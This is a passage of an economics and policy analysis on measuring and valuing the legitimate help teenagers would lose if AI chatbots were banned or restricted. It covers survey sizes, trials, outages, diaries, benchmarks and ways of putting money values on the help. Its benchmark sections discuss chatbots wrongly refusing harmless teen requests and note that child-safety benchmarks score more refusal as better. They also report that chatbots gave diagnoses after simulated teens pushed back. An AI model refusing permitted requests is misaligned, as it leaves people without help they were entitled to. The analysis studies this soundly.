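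Homework help is a useful outcome to measure. AFP's *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026) quotes Tech:NYC, an industry group, as saying that protecting children shouldn't mean "cutting them off from tools that help them learn". The law still allows direct explanations, so if homework help fell in New York relative to other states, the likely reason would be that companies had turned minors away or teenagers had given up on a duller chatbot. Either would support the group's complaint.

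### How many teenagers would it take?

A survey has to be large to detect a modest loss. The number needed in each of two groups is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance (the study's "power") of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 12 to 10 percent:

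n = 7.84 × (0.1056 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 3,800

McClain and colleagues surveyed 1,458 teenagers nationwide. New York has about 6 percent of the American population, so perhaps 85 of them lived there. Among 85 people, an estimate of 12 percent has a margin of error of about 7 points, so a national survey of that size can't detect a 2-point fall in one state.

Even 3,800 is optimistic, because the formula assumes a simple random sample. Pew's margin of error was 3.3 points, compared with 2.6 for a simple random sample of the same size. A survey with the same loss of precision would need about 6,300 teenagers in each group.

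Difference-in-differences needs an even larger sample because it compares four groups rather than two. With simple random samples, it would take about 8,000 teenagers in each group, or 32,000 interviews. If the same teenagers were interviewed on both dates and their answers had a correlation of 0.5, about 4,000 teenagers in New York and 4,000 elsewhere would be enough.

A smaller study could recruit only teenagers who already get this kind of help from a chatbot. Suppose 70 percent of them still do six months later in the comparison states, but only 58 percent do in New York. That is about the same proportional fall as from 12 to 10 percent, and detecting it would take only about 250 teenagers in each place. Finding them would require screening about 2,100 in each, and the study would miss teenagers who would have started using a chatbot for support without the law.

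### Giving or withholding access at random

In a randomised trial, researchers decide by lottery who gets a chatbot, so the groups should differ only by chance at the start. They can offer access to teenagers who don't have it or ask users to go without for a few weeks. They then compare exam marks, mood, sleep or whatever else the chatbot might affect.

Some teenagers will ignore the lottery. Suppose 80 percent of those offered a chatbot use it, and so do 30 percent of those asked to abstain. If the first group scores 0.1 standard deviations higher, the effect of use is:

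effect of use = difference in scores ÷ difference in use = 0.1 ÷ (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.2

This estimate is the effect on teenagers whose chatbot use depended on the lottery. It does not cover those who would have used a chatbot regardless of what the researchers asked, and who may have the most to lose.

The study by Contractor and Reyes is a good model, despite its undergraduate participants, because it tested students both with and without AI and asked how they felt about the work. Those with AI rated their enjoyment 11 percent higher, a benefit that an exam would not have measured. To estimate a ban's effects, though, the control group should have whatever teenagers would still have under a ban. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) comes closer because it assigned participants either ChatGPT or Google to learn about a topic.

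The main bias is that a trial takes the chatbot away from one pupil, while a ban takes it away from everyone in her class. In a trial, she can ask a friend who still has ChatGPT. Under a ban, her friends have lost it too, but her teacher may set different homework or run a lunchtime help session. Assigning whole schools by lottery would capture more of these effects but would require a much larger study. Relying on volunteers adds another bias, because teenagers who agree to give up a chatbot for a month are probably those who need it least.

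### Using outages

Chatbots sometimes stop working, and OpenAI publishes the times of its outages. Researchers can compare students who happened to be working during an outage with similar students who weren't, without asking anyone to give up chatbot access.

*AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) used ChatGPT outages and students' graded answers to estimate the effect of losing access. The researchers measured each student's chatbot use by how closely their submitted answers resembled ChatGPT's, and counted the seconds of outage between the student's first and last submission on each question. They first estimated how much outages reduced use, then how that reduction affected grades. They used outages earlier in the course to measure the effect of past use on later questions. The method could only detect chatbot use when students submitted ChatGPT's solutions, so it missed anyone who asked for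 an explanation and then wrote their own answer.

A similar study of teenagers could use an online maths platform that records when each pupil works. It would need to compare pupils at the same time of day, because outages may be more common when demand is high, such as when homework is due.

An outage is a poor imitation of a ban because it is temporary. A student with a week to finish an essay loses almost nothing by waiting until tomorrow, but one whose essay is due at midnight has no time to find a tutor or borrow a book, so an outage could hurt her more than a ban she had months to prepare for. Both students can also switch to a different chatbot. Outages are therefore better for studying urgent help than for estimating a year's loss.

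### Asking teenagers what they needed

A diary study can record help that a teenager wanted and didn't get. Researchers send a short set of questions to her phone every day or so for a few weeks. They ask what she needed help with, where she looked, what she found, and whether it was any good.

Several existing studies provide parts of this design. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), people who used AI for emotional support kept a diary for two weeks. They answered 12 questions soon after each conversation and could upload the transcript. Researchers asked for at least three entries and sent a reminder every two to four days. But these participants wrote an entry only after talking to a chatbot, so under a ban they would have had nothing to write.

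One of the diary prompts in *Learning by Chatting?* would work better. Participants were asked to describe something they needed to know, the sources they tried, the outcome, and how they felt about it. A teenager can do that whether or not she is allowed to use a chatbot. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) used diaries to study how knowledge workers coped without language models. That situation is closer to a ban, but the participants were again adults.

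Diaries suit teenagers, whose moods and routines change quickly. According to *Participation and Power* (2026), researchers have used diaries to study subjects from everyday stress to self-harm, but whether teenagers keep responding depends on when the prompts arrive, how long the study lasts and how well it fits their day. A prompt during a maths lesson, for example, is likely to go unanswered. The study's team designed its diary app with teenagers.

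Because each person reports many needs, a diary study can be much smaller than a survey. Suppose 300 teenagers each report ten needs in two weeks, 3,000 in all. Needs reported by the same person tend to be alike, and if their correlation is 0.2, the 3,000 are worth about 1,070 independent ones:

3,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 1,070

To detect a rise from 8 to 12 percent in the share of needs that went unmet, researchers would have to record about 880 independent needs before the restriction and 880 after it. A sample of 300 teenagers would be enough if they reported an average of about three independent needs each in both periods.

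Missing diary entries are the main source of bias, because a teenager is least likely to answer a questionnaire on the night she most needs help. Diaries also miss needs that nobody notices. A boy who used to ask a chatbot why the sky is dark at night may stop wondering about such things, and he won't report a need he no longer feels. The questions can change behaviour too, by reminding a teenager each evening that she could have asked someone.

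### Putting the same requests to every system

Researchers can also measure the loss without recruiting teenagers. They write a fixed set of realistic requests, send each one to chatbots under different policies, and give the replies to raters who don't know which policy produced them. To represent a ban, they would replace the chatbot's reply with what a teenager might find instead, such as the first few search results or a page from a textbook.

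Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) built the most developed test of this kind in *SAFE-Teen*. Twelve clinicians helped design it, and clinicians wrote 106 scenarios involving teenagers, which became 983 variants. A language model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. In about half of the conversations, the researchers told the chatbot that the user was 13 to 17 and instructed it to put safety first, avoid romantic role-play and encourage support from trusted people. The chatbots failed 24.9 percent of the applicable safety criteria with these instructions, compared with 43.3 percent without them.

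The same method could measure lost help, but this study measured safety. Its criteria cover acute harm, medical and therapeutic boundaries, and relationships with AI. They sensibly count diagnosing the user as a failure, for example, but no criterion penalizes a chatbot for becoming too cautious to explain what a panic attack is. The study therefore doesn't show whether the instructions reduced the legitimate help teenagers received.

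The test also copied each conversation at a chosen point and continued it with different replies from the simulated teenager. When the teenagers pushed back against a limit, the chatbots became more likely to give a diagnosis or advice on medication. A test of wrongful refusals should also include follow-up messages, because some refusals cause only a short delay. For example, a girl who adds that her question about poisons is for a chemistry lesson may get an answer a minute later.

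Raters could judge whether a chatbot's reply would leave a young person better off, worse off or much the same, which is a better question than whether the chatbot refused. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) asked this of 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners, who saw pairs of chatbot replies to young people in difficult situations. Some practitioners thought that a refusal that offered no other source of help could do harm, because it might teach a lonely child that asking is pointless.

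Language models can do some of the rating, but people need to check them. The model that judged conversations for Mock and colleagues matched the clinicians' majority view 91 percent of the time, but most of those judgements were about whether a criterion applied. Agreement on whether a relevant reply was good enough was moderate (0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and based on just 58 cases.

The main bias comes from the choice of requests. If researchers include too many questions about drugs and too few about fractions, a strict policy will look worse than it is. They should weight each type of request by how often teenagers make it, using donated conversations or company logs. Even then, the result is a loss per request, which can't show whether a real teenager would have asked or what she did next.

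### Do any benchmarks count wrongful refusals to teenagers?

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions for comparing models. Several benchmarks measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, but they cover users in general rather than teenagers. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes two of them: XSTest, with 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, and OR-Bench, with 80,000. Cui, Chiang and colleagues note in *OR-Bench* that it is hard to write harmless questions that models will refuse.

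Scores on these tests may not apply to teenagers, because context changes how often a model refuses. In the legal study, models refused more often when told they were working in a legal setting. Telling a model that the user is 14 could well have a similar effect.

Benchmarks for minors mostly measure the opposite error. They include *MinorBench* (2025), *Safe-Child-LLM* (2025), *CAREBench* (2026) and KIDBench, introduced in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026). KORA, a child-safety project, tests consumer apps through the screens a child would see.

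| Benchmark | Ages | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| *MinorBench* | Children | Share of 299 requests refused, where more is better |
| *Safe-Child-LLM* | 7 to 12 and 13 to 17 | Replies to adversarial requests, on a scale from 0 to 5 |
| *CAREBench* | Minors, and adults who might exploit them | Failures to decline or redirect |
| KIDBench (Arif and colleagues) | 7 to 11 | Safety, suitability and support, with one category of harmless questions |
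| KORA Apps (KORA) | 10 to 12 and 13 to 17 | 26 risks in conversation, and the app's design |
| SAFE-Teen (Mock and colleagues) | 13 to 17 | 22 safety criteria |

None of these seems to score wrongful refusals to teenagers. KIDBench comes closest, because its judge marks a chatbot down for refusing a harmless question, but it only covers children up to age 11. *CAREBench* deliberately leaves out over-refusal, and all of its prompts are ones the model should decline or redirect.

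This omission can make a worse chatbot look better. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, refused 4.3 percent of the *MinorBench* requests under one set of instructions and 97 percent under another, which the benchmark counts as a large improvement. But Cha and colleagues point out that *MinorBench* could treat a question about what happens if someone drinks too much at a party as unsuitable. A fifteen-year-old going to a party has good reason to ask that question.

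Some developers of safety filters for adolescents recognise the problem. *CR4T* (2026) proposes rewriting unsuitable replies, partly because refusals may discourage adolescents from seeking help. *SaplingGuard* (2026) leaves evaluating the wider balance between safety and usefulness to future work.

The missing benchmark wouldn't be hard to build. It would need several hundred legitimate requests from 13- to 17-year-olds, each tested with and without a sign of the user's age. It should run in the apps, as KORA's tests do, because a company's age checks and filters may not apply when researchers connect to the model directly.

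### Consent, withheld help and hidden use

An ethics committee would be right to hesitate over a trial that took emotional support away from teenagers who depend on it. Giving distressed teenagers a chatbot isn't clearly safe either. Mock and colleagues found that chatbots failed to respond properly in 52 percent of cases with indirect signs of suicide risk, and that telling them the user was a teenager made no difference.

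Researchers could reduce the risk by testing homework help first, keeping trials short and giving every participant a person to contact. They could also exclude anyone in crisis, but then the trials couldn't show what happens to the teenagers for whom both the help and the harm matter most. Studying laws and outages raises fewer objections, since they happen anyway.

Studies of minors usually need a parent's permission and the teenager's own agreement. Kim and colleagues asked parents to consent and then pass a separate link to their child, who completed an assent form. That procedure is reasonable for a study that involves reading two made-up conversations, but in a study of secret worries it would exclude every teenager who doesn't want a parent to know she has any. Cha and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that requiring consent leaves out the young people at highest risk, and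 that children hold back sensitive information when they aren't sure it will stay private.

American rules let an ethics committee waive parental permission when requiring it wouldn't protect the child, as in some research on abuse, provided that the child is protected in another way. A waiver might be justified for anonymous diaries about sexuality or family conflict. Researchers still can't promise complete secrecy, because they may have to act if a teenager is in danger. They should tell participants this at the start, even though some will then leave out the most important details.

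After a ban, teenagers may also hide that they still use a chatbot. The survey would then overstate the fall in use. It would also make the lost help look easier to replace than it is, because teenagers who secretly use ChatGPT would seem to be managing well without it.

One remedy is to have each teenager toss a coin in private. Those who get heads say "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly. Nobody can tell what an individual "yes" means, but the researchers can still work out the total. If 56 percent say "yes", the true share is:

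(0.56 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 12 percent

The coin adds so much noise that the survey needs about nine times as many people for the same precision. It would be cheaper to ask teenagers where they got help, without asking whether it was allowed, and to use the coin only with a subsample to estimate how much they hide.

### Which designs to combine

The most useful study would combine three of these designs. The same teenagers in New York and comparison states would keep diaries before and after 1 January 2027, recording the help they needed. On the same dates, researchers would send a fixed set of requests to the main chatbots, using teenage accounts in each state.

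Comparing the states would show how much of the change was due to the law. The diaries would show whether teenagers found help elsewhere, which neither company logs nor a benchmark can reveal. The fixed requests would show whether the chatbots' answers had become less useful. They would also detect changes unrelated to the law, which matters because, as Neugnot-Cerioli notes, a model can change substantially while researchers are still collecting data.

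Together, the results could also distinguish between explanations that look the same in a survey. If New York teenagers report getting less help from chatbots but the fixed requests still get good answers, then either the age checks are turning teenagers away, or teenagers are hiding their use or have lost interest. If the answers have also become worse, the restricted features are the more likely cause.

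Researchers should use randomised trials to estimate the value of homework help, because a diary can't show whether teenagers learned anything. Chatbot outages would offer an easy way to check the estimates for urgent uses.

About 300 current users in New York and 300 elsewhere would be enough to detect large changes, but not small ones or differences between groups such as rural and LGBTQ teenagers. Researchers would have to recruit them before the law takes effect, because teenagers can't reliably recall in March what they needed in December. A study of New York's law would measure only the effect of restricting features. To study a ban, researchers would need to have the diaries and requests ready and start as soon as a company or legislature announces a date.

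## How can the lost help be valued?

A good study of a ban might find that it left 3,000 of teenagers' health questions unanswered, lowered their maths scores by 0.05 standard deviations and caused them to spend more evenings feeling miserable. Comparing these losses with the harm the ban prevents requires a common unit, usually money. Economists can ask people what payment they would want for giving up the chatbot, predict the effect of lost learning on later earnings, or put a price on wellbeing.

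These methods overlap, so an analyst shouldn't add their results together. If a girl would want $30 to go without ChatGPT for a month, that $30 may already include what better marks and calmer evenings are worth to her.

### Asking for a price

Most people use chatbots for free, so economists can't measure a chatbot's value by what people pay. Instead, they measure willingness to accept, the smallest payment a person would take to give something up for a stated time.

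In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) asked American Facebook users to make a single choice between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a stated sum between $1 and $1,000. One participant in 200 had their choice carried out, and the researchers paid only after checking that the person had stayed off Facebook. The share of people who refuse at each price gives a demand curve, and the median value is the price at which half would accept.

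An auction is another way to get honest answers. In *How much is social media worth?* (2018), people bid the amount they would need to be paid to stop using Facebook. If three students bid $5, $20 and $60 in such an auction, the one who bid $5 gives up Facebook and receives $20, the next lowest bid. Exaggerating wouldn't raise her payment, but it could make her lose the auction and miss a payment she would have accepted.

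In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American adults who use AI whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for sums from $1 to $500. This time the question was hypothetical.

| What people would give up | Who answered | Median value | Real payments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2016 | US users | $48.49 a month | Yes |
| Facebook, 2017 | US users | $37.76 a month | Yes |
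| WhatsApp | Students in a European laboratory | €536 a month | Yes |
| Instagram | Students in a European laboratory | €6.79 a month | Yes |
| All search engines, 2017 | US internet users | $17,530 a year | No |
| All generative AI, July 2025 | US adult users | $3.39 a month | No |
| All generative AI, March 2026 | US adult users | $11.48 a month | No |

The mean for generative AI was $98 a month in 2025 and $124.50 in 2026, much higher than the median. Applying the 2026 figures to 1,000 teenagers would give a total monthly loss of $124,500 using the mean and $11,480 using the median. The mean is the right figure for estimating a total, but a small group of users accounts for most of that total. In an earlier survey that Collis has presented, 44 percent of AI users would have given up AI for a month for $1, and 12 percent would have refused $400.

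The mean also depends on the highest offer, which was $500 in the 2026 survey. Twelve percent of users refused that offer, and the calculation omits any value they would report above it. If 10% of all users would also refuse $1,000, raising the cap to $1,000 would add about $50 to the mean (0.1 × $500).

None of these AI surveys included minors. The researchers multiplied the mean by 115 million adult users and by 12 months to get a total of $172 billion a year. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that updates the estimates, puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026. The total rose because more people were using AI, even though the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

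Teenagers could well value chatbots less than adults do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found higher values among older users and among people who used AI for their jobs, who made up nearly half the sample. But values were also higher among people who used AI for information or for technical help such as maths, and many teenagers do both. It would be better to ask teenagers directly. List, Samek and Song (2025) registered a study, *Adolescent Social Media Use and Welfare*, that asks adolescents how much they would have to be paid to give up social media, and much the same design would work for chatbots.

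A practical advantage of willingness to accept is that it already accounts for replacement. A teenager who could get the same help from his sister will ask for less money to give up the chatbot. His price therefore measures the net loss, and subtracting replacement again would understate it. But the price depends on what he thinks he is giving up. He would ask for more money to go a month without any AI than a month without Character.AI, because in the second case he could still use ChatGPT.

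The chief weakness is that answers to hypothetical questions can be implausible. *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls it hard to believe that search engines were worth over $17,000 a year to the typical user. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers suggest that many people need search engines for their jobs. That is plausible, but it is also easy to turn down $17,000 when the offer is hypothetical.

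Money is a particularly awkward measure for teenagers. Twenty dollars may be a month's spending money for one fourteen-year-old and a single lunch for another. If both would lose the same help, the poorer one will probably accept less money to give it up. Adding up the dollar amounts would then count her loss as smaller, even though she may also be the one with no tutor.

### From test scores to earnings

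If a ban lowers what pupils learn, it may also lower what they earn. The economist Eric Hanushek, reviewing American evidence in *The Economic Value of Higher Teacher Quality* (2011), reported that people who scored one standard deviation higher in maths at the end of high school earned roughly 10 to 15 percent more as adults. The calculation is:

value of learning lost = learning lost × earnings effect per standard deviation × lifetime earnings

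Suppose losing chatbot access lowers a sixteen-year-old's maths score by 0.1 standard deviations. If each standard deviation raises lifetime earnings by 12 percent, and those earnings are worth $700,000 today, the loss is $8,400 (0.1 × 0.12 × $700,000).

The chief weakness is the assumption that a gain measured after a few weeks will last until adulthood. In *The Persistence of Teacher-Induced Learning* (2010), Jacob, Lefgren and Sims found that at least three quarters of the test-score gain from having a good teacher disappeared within a year. If chatbot gains fade as quickly, and earnings depend on what remains, the $8,400 falls to $2,100 at most. But Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014) found that pupils of better teachers earned more at age 28 even though much of their test-score gain had faded. Perhaps those teachers also taught habits such as persistence, which a chatbot's explanation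 of quadratic equations seems unlikely to teach.

Counting all the extra earnings as lost could also overstate the total loss, because some of them come from getting a university place or job that would otherwise go to someone else. If a ban lowers every applicant's marks equally, the same number will still get into medical school.

For a pupil who mostly copies answers, the same formula could show a gain in earnings from a ban. The method also gives no value to a story, a calmer evening or an hour saved, so it covers only part of the loss.

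### Putting a price on wellbeing

The British government has a more suitable unit for emotional support, the WELLBY, which is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The low end comes from the value the government places on a year of good health, and the high end from research on how income affects life satisfaction.

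If talking to a chatbot raised a teenager's life satisfaction by 0.2 points for three months, the benefit would be worth £650:

0.2 × 0.25 years × £13,000 = £650

Unlike willingness to accept, this method gives a point of satisfaction the same value whether the teenager is rich or poor. It can also include harm. If another teenager's satisfaction fell by 0.2 points because he stopped seeing friends, the same £650 would count in favour of the ban.

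Nobody has measured how much a chatbot changes a teenager's life satisfaction. The trials of therapy chatbots measured symptoms of distress, and a fall of 0.35 standard deviations in distress can't be converted directly into points on a 10-point scale. The census by Common Sense Media did ask about happiness, but it doesn't show whether AI use affects it. Children who never used AI rated their happiness 0.6 points higher than daily users did. Multiplying that gap by £13,000 would give a cost of £7,800 a year for each daily user, but that figure would be meaningless if unhappy children just use AI more.

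The Treasury's figure also rests on evidence about adults. British researchers have proposed a children's version, the C-WELLBY. It would need a question that a ten-year-old and a sixteen-year-old understand in the same way. It would also need to put a price on a point of satisfaction for people who earn little or nothing, so researchers can't simply look at how income affects their satisfaction. Until researchers agree on a method, using the adult value for teenagers is a reasonable convention, provided the analyst discloses it and tries the whole range.

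### Is a hard month a sign of value or of dependency?

In March 2026, two research teams asked Americans about going without AI for a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked adults whether they would do it in return for money, and counted refusals as evidence of benefit. Common Sense Media asked children about it without mentioning money, and took expecting a hard month as a sign of dependency.

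Only 4 percent of the children who used AI chose "very hard", while 16 percent chose "somewhat hard", 32 percent "not too hard" and 48 percent "not at all hard". Among daily users, 42 percent expected a hard month, compared with 18 percent of weekly users. The adult survey shows the same pattern, with frequency of use the strongest predictor of how much money people wanted. One study presents heavy users' greater reluctance to stop as a benefit of AI, while the other presents it as a warning.

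The answers don't establish either reading, because a girl who would miss her chemistry explanations could tick the same box as a boy who opens Character.AI whenever he feels bored and wishes he didn't.

Self-control problems can inflate the apparent value of a digital product. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tracked the phone use of about 2,000 American adults. They let some participants set optional limits on their own future use of social media and a few other apps. Use in this group fell by about 16 percent, which suggests that many people had been using the apps more than they wanted to. The researchers also paid some participants to cut down for a few weeks, and these people continued to use the apps less after the payments ended, a sign that part of their earlier use had been habit. The researchers fitted a model to these results and estimated that self-control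 problems cause 31 percent of social media use.

The 31 percent estimate is a share of adults' time on social media, so it would be wrong to take 31 percent off a teenager's stated value for a chatbot. People usually value the hours they regret less than their other hours, and some of the regretted hours may have negative value. A homework question also has a natural end, unlike a feed of videos. Companion chatbots are probably closer to social media in this respect.

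Some simple follow-up questions could separate the two readings of the census:

| Follow-up question | An answer that suggests value | An answer that suggests dependency |
|---|---|---|
| What would be hardest about the month? | "Nobody else explains chemistry so I get it" | "I'd keep reaching for my phone" |
| If you could easily use AI less, would you? | No | Yes |
| After a month without it, how much would you want for a second month? | As much as for the first | Much less |

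The second is the easiest to add to a survey. If most of the 42 percent said they were happy with how much they used AI, it would be hard to justify calling them dependent. Their response to an offer of a real limit, like the one Allcott and colleagues made, would be stronger evidence than their stated opinion.

The third question requires an experiment. Suppose a girl wants $30 to give up her chatbot for a month, does so, and then wants only $12 for another month. Some of the $18 drop may be due to habit, or to fear of a month that turned out to be easy. Some may be because she found another source of help, in which case she would also lose less from a lasting ban than she expected. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and found that the participants valued it less afterwards.

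### Would they want it if nobody else had it?

People may also pay for a product they wish didn't exist. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) studied college students' use of TikTok and Instagram. The usual measure compares having an app with being the only one who has lost it, and by that measure the apps benefited students. But being left out is itself unpleasant, and when the researchers allowed for this, the effect on students' welfare became negative.

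According to the 2023 working paper, students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while others stayed on it, but they were willing to pay an average of $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave. On average, then, the students would have welcomed a ban, though an analyst who relied on the first figure alone would conclude that it costs each of them $59.

Homework may involve a similar trap. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents of 13- to 18-year-olds how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. The parents answered for four situations, in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of other teenagers in their state used AI. Their answers had consequences, because a parent whose price exceeded a randomly drawn sum got the subscription and the others got the money.

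Parents offered $1.83 more for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of other teenagers using AI, or about $11 more when 80 percent used it than when 20 percent did. This raised their offer by over 60 percent, so more than a third of the higher offer (0.6 ÷ 1.6) depended on other teenagers having AI. Families would not lose that part of the value if a ban took AI away from everyone.

Forty-four percent of parents said they would prefer that no student could use AI, and the share was 57 percent among those who had been told about the harm from plain GPT-4 in the Turkish trial. The same information hardly changed what parents would pay. When asked why they still let their own child use AI, about a fifth of the parents who wanted a ban said that children who don't use it fall behind, which was the most common type of answer.

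Still, these figures are a poor guide to the value of all chatbot help. Most of the families could already use a free version, so the parents were pricing an upgrade. The information about the trial left out the version with hints, which did no harm, so the 57 percent may overstate opposition to tutoring products. And parents were thinking about school, where pupils compete for marks, whereas a girl who asks a chatbot about her panic attacks benefits about as much however many of her classmates do the same.

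Substitutes can also become more valuable when everyone loses a product at once. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that people valued other social apps much more if all users had to leave TikTok than if only they did, presumably because their friends would be moving too. Help with French verbs doesn't depend on which apps one's friends use, so the correction for this effect should be small for assistants and larger for apps where teenagers share characters and stories.

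The correction for collective traps holds only if most teenagers obey the ban. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026), a study of Australia's ban, found that teenagers wanted two-thirds of their peers to comply before they would. Adherence had fallen to about 5 percent two months later. If a chatbot ban went the same way, a pupil who obeyed would lose the chatbot's explanations and have to compete with classmates who still had them. Her loss could then be as large as the uncorrected figure.

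### The dispute over smokers' lost pleasure

American regulators have already argued about whether to count what people lose when a rule stops them from doing something harmful. In 2011, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a rule requiring graphic warnings on cigarette packs. Its economists estimated the value of the longer, healthier lives of people who would quit, then cut that figure by half to allow for the enjoyment they would lose. For a 2014 proposal to regulate other tobacco products, including e-cigarettes, the FDA cut the estimated health gain by about 70 percent, so a gain of $10 billion would have counted as $3 billion.

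In standard economics, a smoker who knows the risks and smokes anyway has judged that the pleasure is worth them. If a rule makes him stop, he gains years of life but loses something he valued more, so he is worse off by his own judgment. Only smokers who had misjudged the risks, or couldn't stop when they wanted to, would gain overall. Counting the full health benefit would therefore overstate how much better off smokers become.

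Three FDA economists, Ashley, Nardinelli and Lavaty, defended this reasoning in *Estimating the Benefits of Public Health Policies that Reduce Harmful Consumption* (2015). Their rule of thumb starts with the tax that would exactly offset the health costs smokers overlook. Dividing this tax by the full long-term health cost of a pack gives an upper limit on the share of the health benefit that is a true gain. If a pack did $40 of damage to the smoker's health and this tax were $10, at most a quarter of the health benefit would be a true gain.

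Chaloupka, Warner and seven other economists disputed the standard reasoning in *An Evaluation of the FDA's Analysis of the Costs and Benefits of the Graphic Warning Label Regulation* (2015). They argued that it requires an informed adult who chooses freely, and that most smokers never made such a choice. Nearly nine in ten adult daily smokers first tried a cigarette by the age of 18, and they were addicted by the time they understood the risks. Most say they want to quit. Some of the pleasure of a cigarette is also just relief from the craving left by the last one, and people who quit eventually stop needing that relief. The economists concluded that the FDA had greatly understated the net benefits of its rule.

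The critics made the stronger case on tobacco. In March 2015, Reuters reported that health officials planned to use the lost-pleasure adjustment less.

Both objections apply only partly to teenagers and chatbots. The objection about youth has force with tobacco because starting young leads to a lifelong addiction that most smokers regret, but 80% of the children in the census who used AI said a month without it would not be hard. Because the users here are all young, applying that objection strictly would give no weight to anything they say they value, and all the lost help, including help with algebra, would be worth nothing by assumption. Teenagers would also lose more than pleasure, since a correct answer about a symptom is useful whether or not they enjoyed getting it.

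The objection about addiction is stronger for the heaviest users, who may account for most of the total. Suppose that 20 of 100 teenage users would find a month without AI hard and want $40 each to do it, while the other 80 want $2.50 each. The total is $1,000 a month, and $800 of it comes from the 20 heaviest users. If those 20 users' answers reflect real help, a ban costs the whole group $1,000 a month. If they reflect only dependency, it costs $200, before counting any benefit from breaking the habit. An analyst should report both figures until someone has asked the follow-up questions.

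### Whose valuation should count?

A teenager, his father and the adult he becomes may value the same help differently. If a seventeen-year-old spends an hour a night on a fantasy role-play, he may value it highly and his father may think it's a waste of time. At 30, he may remember it fondly or wish he had slept more. If he asks a chatbot whether he might be gay, his father might pay to prevent the conversation, but at 30 he may be grateful that he had it.

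The teenager knows best what she needs and whom else she could ask. But she may not foresee the effects on her exam results, and being without the chatbot may lead her to overrate it, as the undergraduates without AI did in Contractor and Reyes's experiment. So there is good reason to ask teenagers who have recently used a chatbot, and to check their answers about learning against the results of trials.

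Parents shouldn't have the final say over what the help is worth, even though they think further ahead than teenagers and usually pay the bills. They often don't know what their children ask, and the parents' offers for AI subscriptions reflected competition with other families as well as the quality of the help. Letting parents decide would also count their views twice, because the permission test for legitimate help already takes those views into account.

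When the help has lasting effects, the adult the teenager becomes has the strongest claim to judge its value, but researchers can't interview that adult yet. They could ask today's 20-year-olds what they think of their chatbot use at 15, though hindsight would affect the answers. This method will work better in a few years, because the chatbots of 2021 were very different from today's. For now, the nearest substitute is the evidence on later earnings and health.

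It seems best to value enjoyment and everyday help using the teenager's own valuation, and learning and health using evidence about later outcomes. Where parents and teenagers disagree about the value of help with private questions, an analyst should publish both figures, because averaging a teenager's $20 and a parent's −$20 would give zero and hide the disagreement.

### Information as a right

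Some people would object to putting a value on certain kinds of help at all. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children a right to seek and receive information. *General Comment No. 25* (2021), from the UN committee that monitors the convention, explains how the convention applies online. It says governments should protect children from harmful content, but any restriction on children's freedom of expression, including filters and other safety measures, should be lawful, necessary and proportionate. It also says governments should explain the reasons for restrictions to children in language they can understand.

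Treating access to information as a right can give a different answer from valuing it in dollars. Suppose a ban spares 10,000 teenagers a mild annoyance, a benefit worth $5 to each, but keeps one girl from learning that what her uncle does to her is abuse. A calculation in dollars could favour the ban if it valued her loss below $50,000. On the rights-based view, no number of small benefits to others justifies denying her that information, and a government has to look for a way to prevent the harm that doesn't deny it to her.

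The necessity test therefore favours the narrowest rule that works. If removing sexual role-play would prevent nearly as much harm as removing the chatbot, a blanket ban is hard to defend, regardless of how much money a teenager would accept to give up the chatbot. The proportionality test still requires evidence of how much harm the rule prevents and what alternatives children have. A ban on one company's companion characters restricts access to information far less than a ban on every chatbot.

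This view also has limits. The convention gives children a right to protection from abuse and exploitation too, so supporters of a ban can also appeal to rights, and the text doesn't settle which should prevail. A right to information doesn't obviously include a right to get it from a chatbot if a library or a helpline has the same facts. The committee's comments aren't binding, and the United States is the only UN member that hasn't ratified the convention.

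Even so, a legislature could combine the two approaches. It could require any rule to leave teenagers some private, practical way to get information about health, abuse and where to find help, and refuse to trade that away for any sum. It could then compare the rules that meet this condition by putting money values on benefits such as maths explanations, stories and saved time.

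## How large might the loss be, and how does it weigh against the harm prevented?

Nobody can yet say how many teenagers would lose legitimate help under a ban. A rough estimate is still worth making, because it shows which of the missing numbers matter most. For every 1,000 American teenagers, the calculation is:

teenagers who lose help = users × legitimate share × share truly helped × share not replaced

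Users are the teenagers who go to a chatbot for a particular purpose, and surveys count them fairly well. The legitimate share is the proportion whose use counts as legitimate help. The share truly helped is the proportion who end up better off, a stricter test than whether they call the chatbot helpful. The share not replaced is the proportion who would find nothing comparable after a ban. No study has measured the last three for teenagers, so their values below are illustrative assumptions.

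### From 1 teenager to 60

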